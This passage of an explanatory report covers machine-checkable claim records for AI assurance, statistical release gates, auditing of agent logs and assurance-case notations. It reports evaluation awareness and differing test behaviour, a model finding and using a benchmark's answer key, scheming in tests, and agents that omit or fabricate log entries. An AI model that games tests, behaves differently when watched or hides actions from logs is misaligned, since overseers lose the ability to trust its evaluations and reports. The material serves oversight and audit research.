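# Structured, machine-checkable claim records for AI assurance

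## What a structured claim record contains

AI assurance is the work of giving other people justified confidence in a claim about an AI system. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes it as a way to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy a system is. Firms that develop or deploy AI systems do this work, as do outside specialists.

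AI developers mostly state their safety claims in prose, either in a launch announcement or in a system card, a document published with a new model that describes its testing, risks and safeguards. A claim record is a proposed alternative. It is a structured, versioned document that holds one claim about an AI system, split into fields that software can extract without interpreting prose. The fields cover what the claim applies to, the evidence for it, an observation that would show it to be false, and the decision that depends on it. Its readers would be relying parties, meaning the people, organizations and software that act on a claim, such as regulators, buyers, insurers and auditors.

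### Why a sentence is hard to check

The claim "the model is safe to deploy" does not specify the model version, the active filters, the users or the tasks. Nobody can design a test that would refute it, because it leaves open what would count as a refutation, and it commits the developer to nothing if someone finds evidence against it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) treats "our agent is safe" as the same kind of claim. An auditor can't check such a claim, because it comes with no policy to check against and no list of the records that would settle it.

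Real announcements are more specific than that, but they often omit the link between the evidence and the conclusion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that its model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (a jailbreak is a prompt built to get round a model's refusals), against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The same post concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Both statements may well be right, but the post gives no rule that connects them, so a reader can't tell whether a rate of 85% would have stopped the release, or whether the refusal rate played any part in the decision. OpenAI deferred further detail to the system card. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as "significantly more robust" than its predecessors and reported roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour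 in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, but didn't give the two rates behind that ratio. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as a model it had "made safe for general use", and described one concrete safeguard, which sends queries on some topics to a less capable model.

A score is the result of one test, such as 91.5% on one set of prompts. A descriptive claim generalises from the score to how the system behaves across a class of cases, most of them untested. A normative claim adds that this behaviour is good enough for some purpose.

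Each step can fail separately. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) covers the step from a test score to a broader claim. It advises policymakers to ask what is being claimed, what was tested, and whether the two match. Its example is companies that test a model on multiple-choice science questions and then announce that it can reason. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, are more concerned with claims that a system is "safe enough". They treat a claim as normative whenever a paper's abstract, conclusion or policy implications argue for a deployment decision, a threshold crossing or the adequacy of a safeguard. Their proposal excludes benchmark numbers that support no such conclusion.

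### One record, field by field

Suppose a developer wants to release version 3.1 of a model called M. It claims that M 3.1, in a named configuration, gives prohibited help in under 1% of a defined class of requests. The developer, the model and the numbers are all invented. In YAML, a plain-text format for nested fields, the record might look like this:

```yaml
id: exampledev/M/prohibited-help/0007
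record_version: 2
claim: M 3.1 gives prohibited help in under 1% of class-R requests
scope:
  model_version: "3.1"
  configuration: chat-default-14   # system prompt, filters, no tools
  requests: class R, definition 4  # single-turn, English
  users: public chat accounts
  period: 2026-11-02 to 2027-02-02
evidence:
  test_suite: R-suite 4
  test_suite_hash: 5c1e...a907
  grader: rubric G, version 2
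  requests_tested: 2000
  prohibited_answers: 11
  upper_bound_95: 0.0091
falsifier: >
  30 or more prohibited answers in 2,000 fresh class-R requests,
  same configuration and grader
gate:
  decision: general release
  rule: upper_bound_95 < 0.01
author: Example Developer, safety evaluation team
expires: 2027-02-02
status: current
history:
  - version 1, 2026-10-12: claim, falsifier and gate fixed
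  - version 2, 2026-11-02: test results added
signature: (computed over all fields above)
```

A claim's identifier never changes, so that other people can cite it. The record's version number goes up with each change. The model's version number is separate and is part of the scope.

Scope is the most important part of a claim record. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that authors state which system they evaluated, in what environment, with which components around the model, and what uncertainty remains. In their hypothetical example, a developer altered a launch-candidate checkpoint to refuse less and tested it offline with the full set of safety filters disabled. A result from that setup is evidence about the model's underlying capability, but only weak evidence about the product. The record for M is the reverse case, since `chat-default-14` is the configuration that customers get.

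Tightening a claim's scope makes it cover less. Zhao takes a firm's statement that "a person approves every external email" and rewrites it until an auditor could check it. The rewritten claim covers only emails with attachments, sent in March 2026, under version 3 of one policy, and it counts prior approval of a whole batch as approval. Readers of the original statement would have assumed more. Similarly, the record for M does not cover long conversations, other languages or M with tools attached.

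The evidence field holds raw counts as well as a summary. Eleven prohibited answers in 2,000 is a rate of 0.55%, and the upper bound of 0.91% accounts for sampling error. The grader, whether a person or a program, matters as much as the prompts because it decides which answers count as prohibited help. The string beside the test suite is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. If anyone alters a single prompt in the suite, the fingerprint no longer matches.

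The gate makes the release conditional on a result, and 13 prohibited answers would have blocked it. The falsifier is an observation, named in advance, that would show the claim to be false. Outsiders with access to the configuration and the grader can test for it. A fresh run with 22 prohibited answers would neither meet the gate nor trigger the falsifier, so its verdict would be "undecided". The listing has no field for the verdict, which is left to whoever checks the claim.

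The gate also makes a normative claim, that 1% is low enough, which nothing in the record shows. A limit of 1% would look very high if class R were requests for help with nerve agents, and needlessly strict if it were requests for mild profanity. The record only states the limit so that people can dispute it.

The author, expiry, status and history fields guard against a mismatch between a claim and the evidence and approval attached to it. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when one person approves a claim and another then edits it. The evidence and approval are authentic but still refer to the old wording, so the claim looks better supported than it is. With M, this would happen if the developer shipped version 3.2 and left the old test results in place.

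A calendar date is a crude defence against stale claims, because the configuration may change the day after the test. Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, built a more precise defence for software written by AI agents. Their tool attaches each claim about code, such as "the tests pass", to a hash of that code and everything it depends on, so the claim goes stale as soon as any of it changes. They compared choices of what to hash on five public code repositories. Hashing the whole repository made every claim stale after any edit. Hashing only the module that a claim mentions missed 23% to 68% of the claims that needed a new check. Including the dependencies missed none in principle, and sent between 7.9% and 81.9% of claims back for checking. The tool also works out a claim's status from the history each time instead of storing it, so the status can't disagree with the history.

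It is less clear whether this carries over to M. A developer could hash the system prompt, the filter settings and the model file together. But code has explicit imports that show what depends on what, and nobody has an equivalent way to trace how rewording a system prompt affects a refusal rate. The cautious rule would be to void the record after any change, which would mean a lot of testing for a product that changes weekly.

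Parts of this record already exist elsewhere. CycloneDX's *Attestations*, part of a format for describing software products and their components, defines claims in JSON, a plain-text data format. Each claim has a target, a predicate, reasoning, evidence and counter-evidence, and each piece of evidence has an author, a reviewer, a creation date and an expiry date. The published example has a field for counter-evidence that someone has already found, but no field for a falsifier named beforehand or for a rule that ties a decision to the result.

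The requirements are looser in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It requires fields that identify the model but makes the evaluation field optional. Its template covers only the model and leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no defined place for `chat-default-14` with its filters.

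### Five levels of checking

"Software can check the record" may mean any of five things.

| Level | The question for M | Can software settle it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Are all the required fields there, with values of the right type? | Yes |
| Integrity | Is this the file the developer signed, unaltered? | Yes, given the developer's public key |
| Arithmetic | Do 11 prohibited answers in 2,000 meet the gate? | Yes, taking the counts as given |
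| Repeatability | Does the same test on the same configuration give the same result? | Only with access to the model, the test and the grader |
| Truth | Does M 3.1, as people use it, give prohibited help in under 1% of class-R requests? | No |

Format checking needs a schema, the formal list of fields, types and permitted values that a record must follow. A program compares the record with the schema and rejects the record if the expiry date is missing or if `prohibited_answers` contains the word "few". The program can't tell whether the falsifier makes sense, because that field is free text. Free text is machine-readable, meaning that software can find and display it, but its content isn't machine-checkable. Amironesei and Dunietz accept this compromise and suggest attaching free text to broad labelled fields when the information doesn't fit a stricter form.

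The main tool for integrity is the digital signature, a code computed from the file with a secret key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the file and that it has not changed since. A timestamp records when something happened. It is more trustworthy if someone other than the author sets it, because otherwise a developer could write the gate after seeing the results and backdate it. A registry is a public store that gives each record a permanent identifier and keeps its history. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) sets out an internet standard for a similar system, which it compares to a notary. The system is a log that accepts additions but no deletions and returns a signed receipt for each entry.

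These tools do not establish that a signed claim is true. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that their log cannot prevent an issuer from being dishonest, only make the issuer accountable, and that a signature can still verify after people have found the signed information unreliable. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a family of formats for signed claims, most of which were finished standards by May 2025, according to its *Verifiable Credentials Overview* (2025). W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) also warns that the fact that software can verify a credential does not imply that its claims are true.

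An intact file may still be incomplete. In a teaching case that Zhao constructs, an AI agent's log is signed, every entry is chained to the one before, and the whole log verifies. But the log lists three emails, while the mail gateway, which the agent does not control, shows four.

The arithmetic is the easiest part to automate, and small working versions exist. *Geist in the Machine* (2026), a paper on AI in teaching and research, keeps 119 of its own quantitative claims as YAML entries. Each entry has a pattern that finds the sentence in the text, a small program that fetches the value from the data, and a test that compares the two. If a claim rests on another claim that has failed, the software blocks it without evaluating it. These checks catch numbers that no longer match the data, but they can't detect errors in the data itself.

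The file alone is not enough to rerun a test. Zhao describes a simple case, in which a benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations runs offline in about a second and reproduced its published output byte for byte on a fresh installation. M would be harder to rerun. Language models usually produce their answers with some randomness, so "the same result" needs a stated tolerance, and an outsider can rerun the test only if the developer still offers that exact configuration. Even Zhao's reproducible result is limited evidence about performance outside the benchmark. On one of the benchmark's six data sources, a rule that used only the order of the declarations got a perfect score, so the score there reflected how the dataset was built. Zhao adds that none of the results show the method would work in a new deployment.

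The remaining question is whether the claim is true. The requests that people send in January may not resemble class R. The grader may miss prohibited help that is politely phrased, and if so, it will miss it again on every rerun. Vishwarupe and colleagues also cite the *International AI Safety Report*'s finding that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Software can gather evidence on all of this, for instance by sampling live traffic, but a person or institution has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

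### Hopes and doubts

Advocates hope structured claim records will have three advantages over prose. First, Amironesei and Dunietz expect models to be easier to search for and compare when their documentation follows shared conventions. Second, claims would expire automatically when the system changes, so nobody would have to remember to withdraw them. Third, corrections would be public. If a registry kept old versions, outsiders could see that a developer had changed a threshold or withdrawn a claim, and they would have a fixed version of each claim to challenge.

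The first doubt about structured records is that they can suggest false precision. A record with a hash, a signature and a bound given to four decimal places looks more certain than a paragraph, even if both rest on the same weak test. Tiwari and colleagues warn that people may read the tool they built as a guarantee, when its checks only set a minimum.

Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a full inventory of the safety claims in one research paper may take its authors several hours, and a deployed product would need its records renewed with each release. Amironesei and Dunietz add that more thorough documents are harder to keep current.

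Vishwarupe and colleagues expect some gaming under their own proposal. Authors might pick a disclosure category that keeps more secret than their material requires, or a developer might train a small but dangerous model that stays under the computing threshold at which the rules apply. In M's record, the first place to check for gaming would be the definition of class R, because the developer wrote it.

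## Formal analysis of what records and tests can settle

A check on a claim can be inconclusive even when the record is well formed, intact and truthful. Sometimes this is for mathematical reasons, such as when two different histories leave identical logs or a test is too small to distinguish a good model from a bad one. Better file formats don't help with either problem, but working out beforehand which evidence could settle the claim does. Zhao does this for agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending email.

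### Claims about what an agent did

Zhao calls a claim auditable when its author has fixed four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes each one, and the rule for deciding. An auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The idea comes from ordinary assurance work, where practitioners ask whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is available before they accept a job.

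Most of this matches the fields in M's record. The addition is the author of each piece of evidence. An entry that an agent wrote about itself doesn't deserve the same trust as one that a mail server wrote about the agent, even if their content is identical. M's record names an author for the whole record but not for the test counts.

For a claim that every action met a policy, the verdict is "supported" if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one complied. It is "contradicted" if the records show even one violation. Otherwise it is "undecided" (Zhao's word is "undecidable"), and the auditor has to name the missing record.

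The email example is hypothetical and has five states of evidence. A firm's agent reads a folder, summarizes it and emails documents. The claim narrows "a person approves every external email" to "whenever the agent emailed an attachment to an outside address in March, it followed the firm's policy." The policy requires a grant, which is a permission that a separate authorization server issues after a signed-in person approves it. The grant must specify the recipient and the hash of the attachment. The agent keeps its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway logs deliveries.

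From the agent's configuration alone, the auditor learns that the agent may email any domain and that someone has set up an approval step. The configuration contains no emails, so the claim about March is undecided. With all three logs, the auditor can confirm that an individual email complied. In the example, the server logged a person's approval, the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, and the recipient and hash match. To confirm the claim, the auditor needs the same match for every other email in March.

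The gateway also delivered an email to a press address, and the agent's log shows that a user confirmed it in the chat window. The server's log is complete for the period and contains no grant covering the email. A confirmation in the agent's own interface isn't a grant, so the email broke the policy, and one violation contradicts the whole claim. The verdict doesn't establish whether the user wanted to send the email.

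In the remaining two states, a grant is missing and the verdict on the email is still "undecided". In one, the server lost its log for the relevant hour during a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so calling the email a violation would be an error, and the lost log is a separate failing. In the other, the signed log has one email fewer than the gateway recorded. The extra email has no grant, but a person might have sent it from the same account.

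### Why a signed log is not enough

Zhao proves that, without certain evidence, no careful auditor can return "supported". A decision rule is sound if it never wrongly returns "supported" or "contradicted". All the proofs rest on the observation that a sound rule must return "undecided" if two possible histories would leave the same records and the claim is true in one but false in the other. Either of the other answers would be wrong in one of the histories.

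The proofs assume that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes and signs its own records. It may leave actions out but never records one it did not take. Independent writers, such as the mail gateway, are outside its control and accurately record whatever passes through them.

The evidence must include coverage of the agent's emails that doesn't depend on the agent's own log. If the agent sends a non-compliant email and fails to log it, its log is the same as if it had sent only the compliant ones. An auditor who reads only that log can therefore never return "supported" for the claim that all the agent's emails complied.

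The evidence must also tie each approval to the action's arguments, the values that determine its effect. Here those are the recipient and the attachment. If the independent records show that a person approved an email but omit the attachment, they are also consistent with a history in which nobody approved that attachment.

Finally, showing that a log is complete takes different evidence from showing that it is intact. Signatures and hash chains, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, protect only the entries that exist. Omitting an email changes none of those entries, so the log verifies whether or not there was an email to record. Depositing a checkpoint of the log with an outsider doesn't help either, because the email was never in the log. Zhao cites an experiment in which a hash chain kept by an agent's own software flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications,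 while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than establishing it. One email in scope and a complete grant log with no matching grant are enough, because the violation occurred in every history that fits those records.

The mathematics is simple, and the conclusions depend mostly on the assumptions. In the example, other teams in the same firm run the gateway and the authorization server, so they are only as independent as the firm makes them. The assumption that agents never invent entries also fits poorly with an experiment that planted fabrications. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a gateway helps only if no email can bypass it. Zhao hasn't tested the method, but describes a test that would plant known violations, delete records, re-sign the trimmed logs and count the wrong verdicts. Even then, the method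 could not settle some questions, such as whether the person who approved an email understood it.

The coverage result applies to M too. The developer recorded the count of 2,000 requests itself, and its signature would still verify if it had run other batches and left them out. The record therefore can't rule out repeated private testing. Ruling it out would require a count by someone outside the evaluation team.

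### Failing a gate is not the same as being wrong

Even a complete and honest count is subject to chance. M's gate requires the 95% upper bound on its rate of prohibited answers to be under 1%. A test needs at least 299 requests to be able to pass this gate, and the developer tested 2,000.

Suppose M's true rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no prohibited answers in 299 trials is (1 − p)^299. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

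```
(1 − p)^299 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/299) = 0.00997
```

With 298 clean trials, the bound is 0.010002, which is slightly too high. 299 clean trials support the claim, in the sense that a model with a rate of 1% or more would produce that result less than 5% of the time. One prohibited answer in 299 trials raises the bound to about 1.58%, and M fails the gate.

That failure doesn't show that M's rate is 1% or more. A test contradicts the claim only if the lower bound on the rate is above 1%, which takes a count that a model with a rate of exactly 1% would rarely produce. Such a model gives about three prohibited answers in 299 trials on average. It gives six or more 8.2% of the time, and seven or more 3.2% of the time. Seven is therefore the lowest count that contradicts the claim at the 5% level, and any count from one to six leaves it undecided.

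The same formula shows how often each verdict would come up for models with different true rates.

| True rate | Supported (0 prohibited answers) | Undecided (1 to 6) | Contradicted (7 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 26% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 78% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 5% | 92% | 3% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 61% | 39% |

A model with a true rate of 0.5% satisfies the claim comfortably but still fails the gate 78% of the time. The headline "M fails its safety gate" would be accurate, but a reader who concluded that M's rate is above 1% would be wrong. With a larger test of 2,000 requests, where the gate allows up to 12 prohibited answers, the same model passes about 79% of the time.

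A gate like this puts the burden of proof on the developer, so an undecided claim blocks the release. A regulator who wanted to penalize a false claim would presumably need to show that it is false. M's falsifier is designed for that purpose, since 30 prohibited answers in 2,000 put the lower bound on the rate of prohibited answers at about 1.08%.

All of this depends on the trials being independent. If the 299 prompts are rewordings of 30 originals, the evidence is closer to 30 trials, and no failures in 30 trials gives an upper bound of 9.5%. Zhu and Chang (2026) were strict about this in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*. They ran 3,456,000 simulated episodes, but for their main safety result they counted only the 20 distinct components they could assess. None of the 20 gave a false alarm, so the upper bound was 13.9%.

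### One verdict per claim

Zhu and Chang studied a simulated decision-making system under three levels of demand. They planted faults in its components and asked whether summary records of its behaviour would reveal them. They reported the results under separate labels and ruled out an overall pass-or-fail verdict.

The experiment ran as planned and passed all 56 validation checks, which earned it only the label "executed". The false-alarm bound of 13.9% met the 20% limit set beforehand, so that part was labelled "safety confirmed". Of 72 combinations of component and demand level, 17 had too little clean data to score, and one more was excluded when the clean data were compared with current data. These were counted as abstentions. Each hypothesis about what makes a fault visible received its own pass or fail.

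They keep the labels apart so that one result isn't used to offset another. Good coverage can't make up for false alarms, and a disappointing result on one question shouldn't lead anyone to change the denominator on another. The same reasoning applies to M, where a reader couldn't tell whether a bare "pass" meant that the test ran correctly or that the rate was under 1%.

Pooling can mislead in the same way. A separate detector, meant to notice when conditions had changed, went off in 29 of 45 fault-free batches. It went off in none of the 15 batches at the demand level Zhu and Chang had used to set it, but in 15 of 15 and 14 of 15 at the other two levels, where it was responding to a real change in demand. Treating the pooled 64% as a false-alarm rate would count those correct responses as errors.

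Whoever decides whether to release M still needs a single answer. A gate can provide one by listing the labels it depends on and stating what happens if any of them is "undecided". Drawing a broad conclusion from many claims requires an explicit argument, which an assurance case provides. The evidence for separate labels is also limited, since it comes from one simulator, and Zhu and Chang warn against applying its thresholds to other systems.

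### When behaviour in a test differs from behaviour in use

The gate arithmetic concerns M's rate under test conditions, but the claim is about public users. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the gap between the two. For a behaviour such as giving prohibited help, let P_T be the average rate in test-like contexts and P_D the average rate on the same tasks in contexts that resemble ordinary use. The Evaluation Differential is P_T − P_D.

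A context here includes the system prompt, the available tools and any cue that suggests a benchmark. The scoring must work the same way in both contexts, or a difference in grading would look like a change in the model. Each behaviour has its own differential, so a model has no single overall figure.

Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score can't reveal the differential between test-like and ordinary contexts. Suppose two models are each tested on an even mix of the two. The first shows the behaviour every time in test-like contexts and never in ordinary ones, while the second shows it half the time in both. Both models average 50%, but the differential is 100 percentage points for the first and zero for the second. Averaging over more runs wouldn't distinguish them, because their true averages are equal.

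The proof is a short counterexample. Reporting the two contexts separately is enough to avoid it, but this requires testing both. M's 2,000 requests all came from a test suite, so the record contains no measurement of P_D.

What a known differential does to a claim depends on the claim's form. Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish four cases:

- An ED-stable claim survives. If a model did something in a test, it remains true that the model can do it under those conditions. An upper limit also survives if there is evidence that the test brings out more of the bad behaviour than ordinary use does.
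- An ED-degraded claim gets weaker. This is typical of claims about how often something happens in use, where the test narrows the range without fixing the rate.
- An ED-inverted claim fails. The test result is on the safe side of a limit, and the gap is large enough to put the rate in use on the wrong side.
- An ED-undetermined claim is one for which nobody can estimate the gap.

Their example of inversion starts with a test that finds scheming, or covert pursuit of the model's own aims, in 5% of runs. The developer claims that the rate in use, P_D, is at most 10%. Suppose other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points because the model schemes less when tested. Then P_D is 5 − (−20), or 25%. The −20 is an illustrative assumption that nobody has measured.

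M has a much smaller margin. It scored 0.55% against a limit of 1%, so if that is its true rate under test, a rate in use 0.45 percentage points higher would make the claim false. The confidence bound does not rule this out, because it covers only sampling error within the test.

### Evidence that models recognize tests

In the best-known incident, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was being tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. Vishwarupe and colleagues recount that the model guessed from the style of a question that it was in a benchmark, worked out which one, found the answer key and used it. After a better filter flagged 11 unintended solutions, Anthropic lowered the score for a team of agents slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%. When it reran those 11 problems with the leaks removed, eight of the answers were still correct.

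Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that test recognition is much more common than such incidents. The method trains one copy of a model to describe another copy's internal activity in words. A third copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description, and a close reconstruction is treated as evidence for the description. The descriptions showed signs of test recognition on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% of the time in a test for destructive actions while coding. They showed such signs in under 1% of real conversations, which came from users who had opted in to training.

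These percentages are less reliable than they look. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes include details that aren't in the text, so its researchers read them for recurring themes and look for independent confirmation. No one measured whether the models behaved differently on the problems where the signs appeared, either. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore class the SWE-bench claim as undetermined.

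In one test for destructive actions, Anthropic found explicit remarks about possibly being tested in about 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts, compared with roughly 1% for three other Claude models. Most of these remarks followed inconsistencies in the simulation, which suggests that better simulations would reduce them.

Statements of this kind are often rare. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports an experiment in which 11 of 15 models stayed below 5% in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports an extremely low rate, but warns that models are probably sometimes aware of a test without showing it.

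Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) provide good evidence for that warning in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They examined six models whose internals are open to researchers and found in each an internal signal that separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely correlated from prompt to prompt with what the model wrote.

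In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts as tests or real use. Given one of each, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each closed-source family did best. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, since a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise.

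It is less clear whether recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues rely on an experiment by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert behaviour and introducing such reasoning reduced it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did, and evidence that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. A claim record would do better to report a measured gap in behaviour than a recognition rate.

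Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's outputs expressed suspicion too often for the tests to be reliable. The verdict in a claim record for this case would be "undecided".

### The TRACE audit

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose TRACE (Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation), in which an auditor estimates the differential and rewrites the claim to fit it. An auditor of M would first copy the developer's claim word for word and note the behaviour, scoring method, 1% limit and model version.

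The auditor then builds two sets of contexts, one test-like and one like ordinary use. People who don't know which is which try to tell them apart, and the auditor lists the cues that reveal the tests. Next, the auditor surveys the available evidence. An outsider with ordinary access can measure M's behaviour and read its remarks about tests, but usually can't inspect its internals.

The central step is a replay, in which the auditor reruns the test tasks in the ordinary-looking contexts, on the same version of M, and computes the gap with its uncertainty. Removing the suspicious cues one at a time shows which ones matter. The auditor then publishes the original claim beside a restricted one. If the replay proved impossible, the restricted claim about M might be "under 1% of class-R requests in R-suite 4, rate in public use unknown".

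The proposal includes a claim registry, which would give each claim in a system card an identifier linked to its behaviour, scoring method, contexts, evidence and current restricted wording. Later audits could revise a claim without a rewrite of the safety report. Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine AI safety institutes in several countries maintaining the registry together.

So far, TRACE has been applied only to incidents that had already been published, with no new replays. In the OpenAI and Apollo case, the published results suggest that the test understates scheming, but they don't include a limit that the auditor could use, so nobody can say whether a claim about deployment fails.

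### How could anyone sample real use?

TRACE depends on the sample of ordinary use, which doesn't exist before release. M's gate determines whether the public gets M 3.1, so no log yet contains the public's conversations with it.

An auditor could take conversations that people had with another model, remove the last answers and have M write new ones. Li and colleagues tested this and found that traces of the original model remained even after they replaced the last nine messages. The identity of the original model explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts appeared, and replacing more messages didn't reliably reduce that share. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the same model family. The conversations they used came from public sources, and they doubt that these match any provider's actual traffic.

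After release, the developer can sample real class-R requests, but if one conversation in 10,000 contained one, finding 299 would take about three million conversations. The developer would need a way to pick them out, and a classifier that missed politely phrased requests would bias the sample. The developer also holds the logs, and users may not want outsiders to read them.

It is also hard to decide what counts as ordinary use, which Vishwarupe and colleagues call the central governance question. If the developer alone defines it, the audit reproduces the information imbalance it was meant to correct. They ask for definitions that others can contest, disclosure of how much of the test the auditor replayed, and a role for independent auditors. They also suggest trying several definitions to see whether the answer changes. Some tasks exist only as tests, and claims based on them stay undetermined.

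It would make sense to keep two records for M. The first would cover M's behaviour in the test suite and determine whether M is released. The second would cover M's behaviour in public use, start as "undecided", and determine whether M stays available.

### A gate that depends on a forecast

M's gate takes a count as its input, but some gates take a judgement. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the company's statements about this threshold. In an amended prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November 2026 it filed a second amendment stating that it had done so. The company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what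 it had observed from current models.

The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card assessed only Mythos 5.2, while the filing relied on a forecast of the company's future progress. Separate scope fields would have made this difference obvious. Software could also confirm who made the determination and when, but not whether it was right, because the gate's input is what Anthropic's staff expect.

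The question still required judgment even when an evaluator had close access to the evidence. METR, an independent evaluator, had extensive access to Anthropic's non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

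Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers. Outsiders can therefore read METR's conclusion but can't retrace most of the reasoning. According to the assessment, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers on both sides were unsure how to interpret it.

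A gate based on expectation can still be sensible, because a policy that waited for observed acceleration might give its warning after the event. A claim record could make the forecast testable by stating a probability, a date and a measure of progress that would count against it. People could then score the forecast on that date, though the decision that depended on it would have been made long before.

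## Assurance case notations and their record in safety engineering

M's record supports one narrow claim about prohibited help, but the decision to release M depends on the much broader claim that M is safe enough for the public. An assurance case connects the two claims with a structured argument backed by evidence. Engineers call it a safety case when the broad claim is about safety, and they have written safety cases for decades. *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) traces the practice to regulations that the UK government introduced after the Windscale nuclear accident of the late 1950s. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration strongly recommends that makers of new infusion pumps submit a safety case.

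### How claims combine into an argument

A safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, *LLMs as Judges*, 2025). Ambiguous wording and cross-references make arguments of that length hard to follow in prose, and many engineers therefore draw them as diagrams. The most common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s.

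A GSN diagram is a tree. Its goals are claims, and the top goal is the claim the decision depends on. A strategy explains how lower goals support a higher one. A solution is an item of evidence, such as a test report. Context elements state the setting in which a claim applies, and assumptions state what the authors take for granted. Authors mark a goal as undeveloped if they haven't supported it yet.

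With indentation in place of boxes and arrows, part of a safety case for M might look like this:

```
G1  M 3.1 is acceptably safe for general release
    Context C1: chat-default-14, public chat accounts
    S1  Argue over each way that M could cause serious harm
        Assumption A1: the list of harms is complete
        G2  M gives prohibited help rarely enough
            G3  M gives prohibited help in under 1% of class-R requests
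                Sn1  R-suite 4: 11 prohibited answers in 2,000
            G4  A rate under 1% is tolerable for class R  [undeveloped]
        G5  M does not seriously mislead users  [undeveloped]
```

G3 is the claim in M's record, and Sn1 is its evidence. G4 has no evidence, and data alone could never establish it. Researchers could estimate how often people act on prohibited answers and how much harm results, but not how much harm is acceptable in return for the model's benefits. The step from G3 to G2 therefore depends on a value judgment. A1 has a different weakness, which is that no search can show the list of harms is complete, although testers can refute A1 by finding a harm that isn't on the list.

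Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which also dates from the 1990s, has almost the same structure, with claims instead of goals, arguments instead of strategies, and evidence instead of solutions. The Object Management Group, an industry body that sets software standards, publishes the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), which is built on the same three concepts. A metamodel formally defines which elements a model may contain and how they may connect. Tools that follow SACM can exchange a case as a file that includes the links between claims, whereas software could read only boxes and lines from a drawing. The text of each claim is still ordinary prose.

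### Assurance 2.0 and the search for doubts

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a stricter version of CAE. In current practice, many steps are inductive, meaning the lower claims make the higher one likely but don't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be deductive wherever possible, so that the higher claim must be true if the lower ones are.

In M's tree, G3 and G4 together guarantee G2. The strategy S1 isn't deductive yet, because every goal below it could be true without guaranteeing the goal above. It needs A1 as a claim with its own evidence, and another claim that the individual risks remain acceptable when added together. Where authors can't yet justify a step, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a placeholder claim to the effect of "something missing here". The placeholder has no evidence, so the gap stays visible.

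They also ask how well evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. For evidence *e* and claim *c*, one measure they discuss, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

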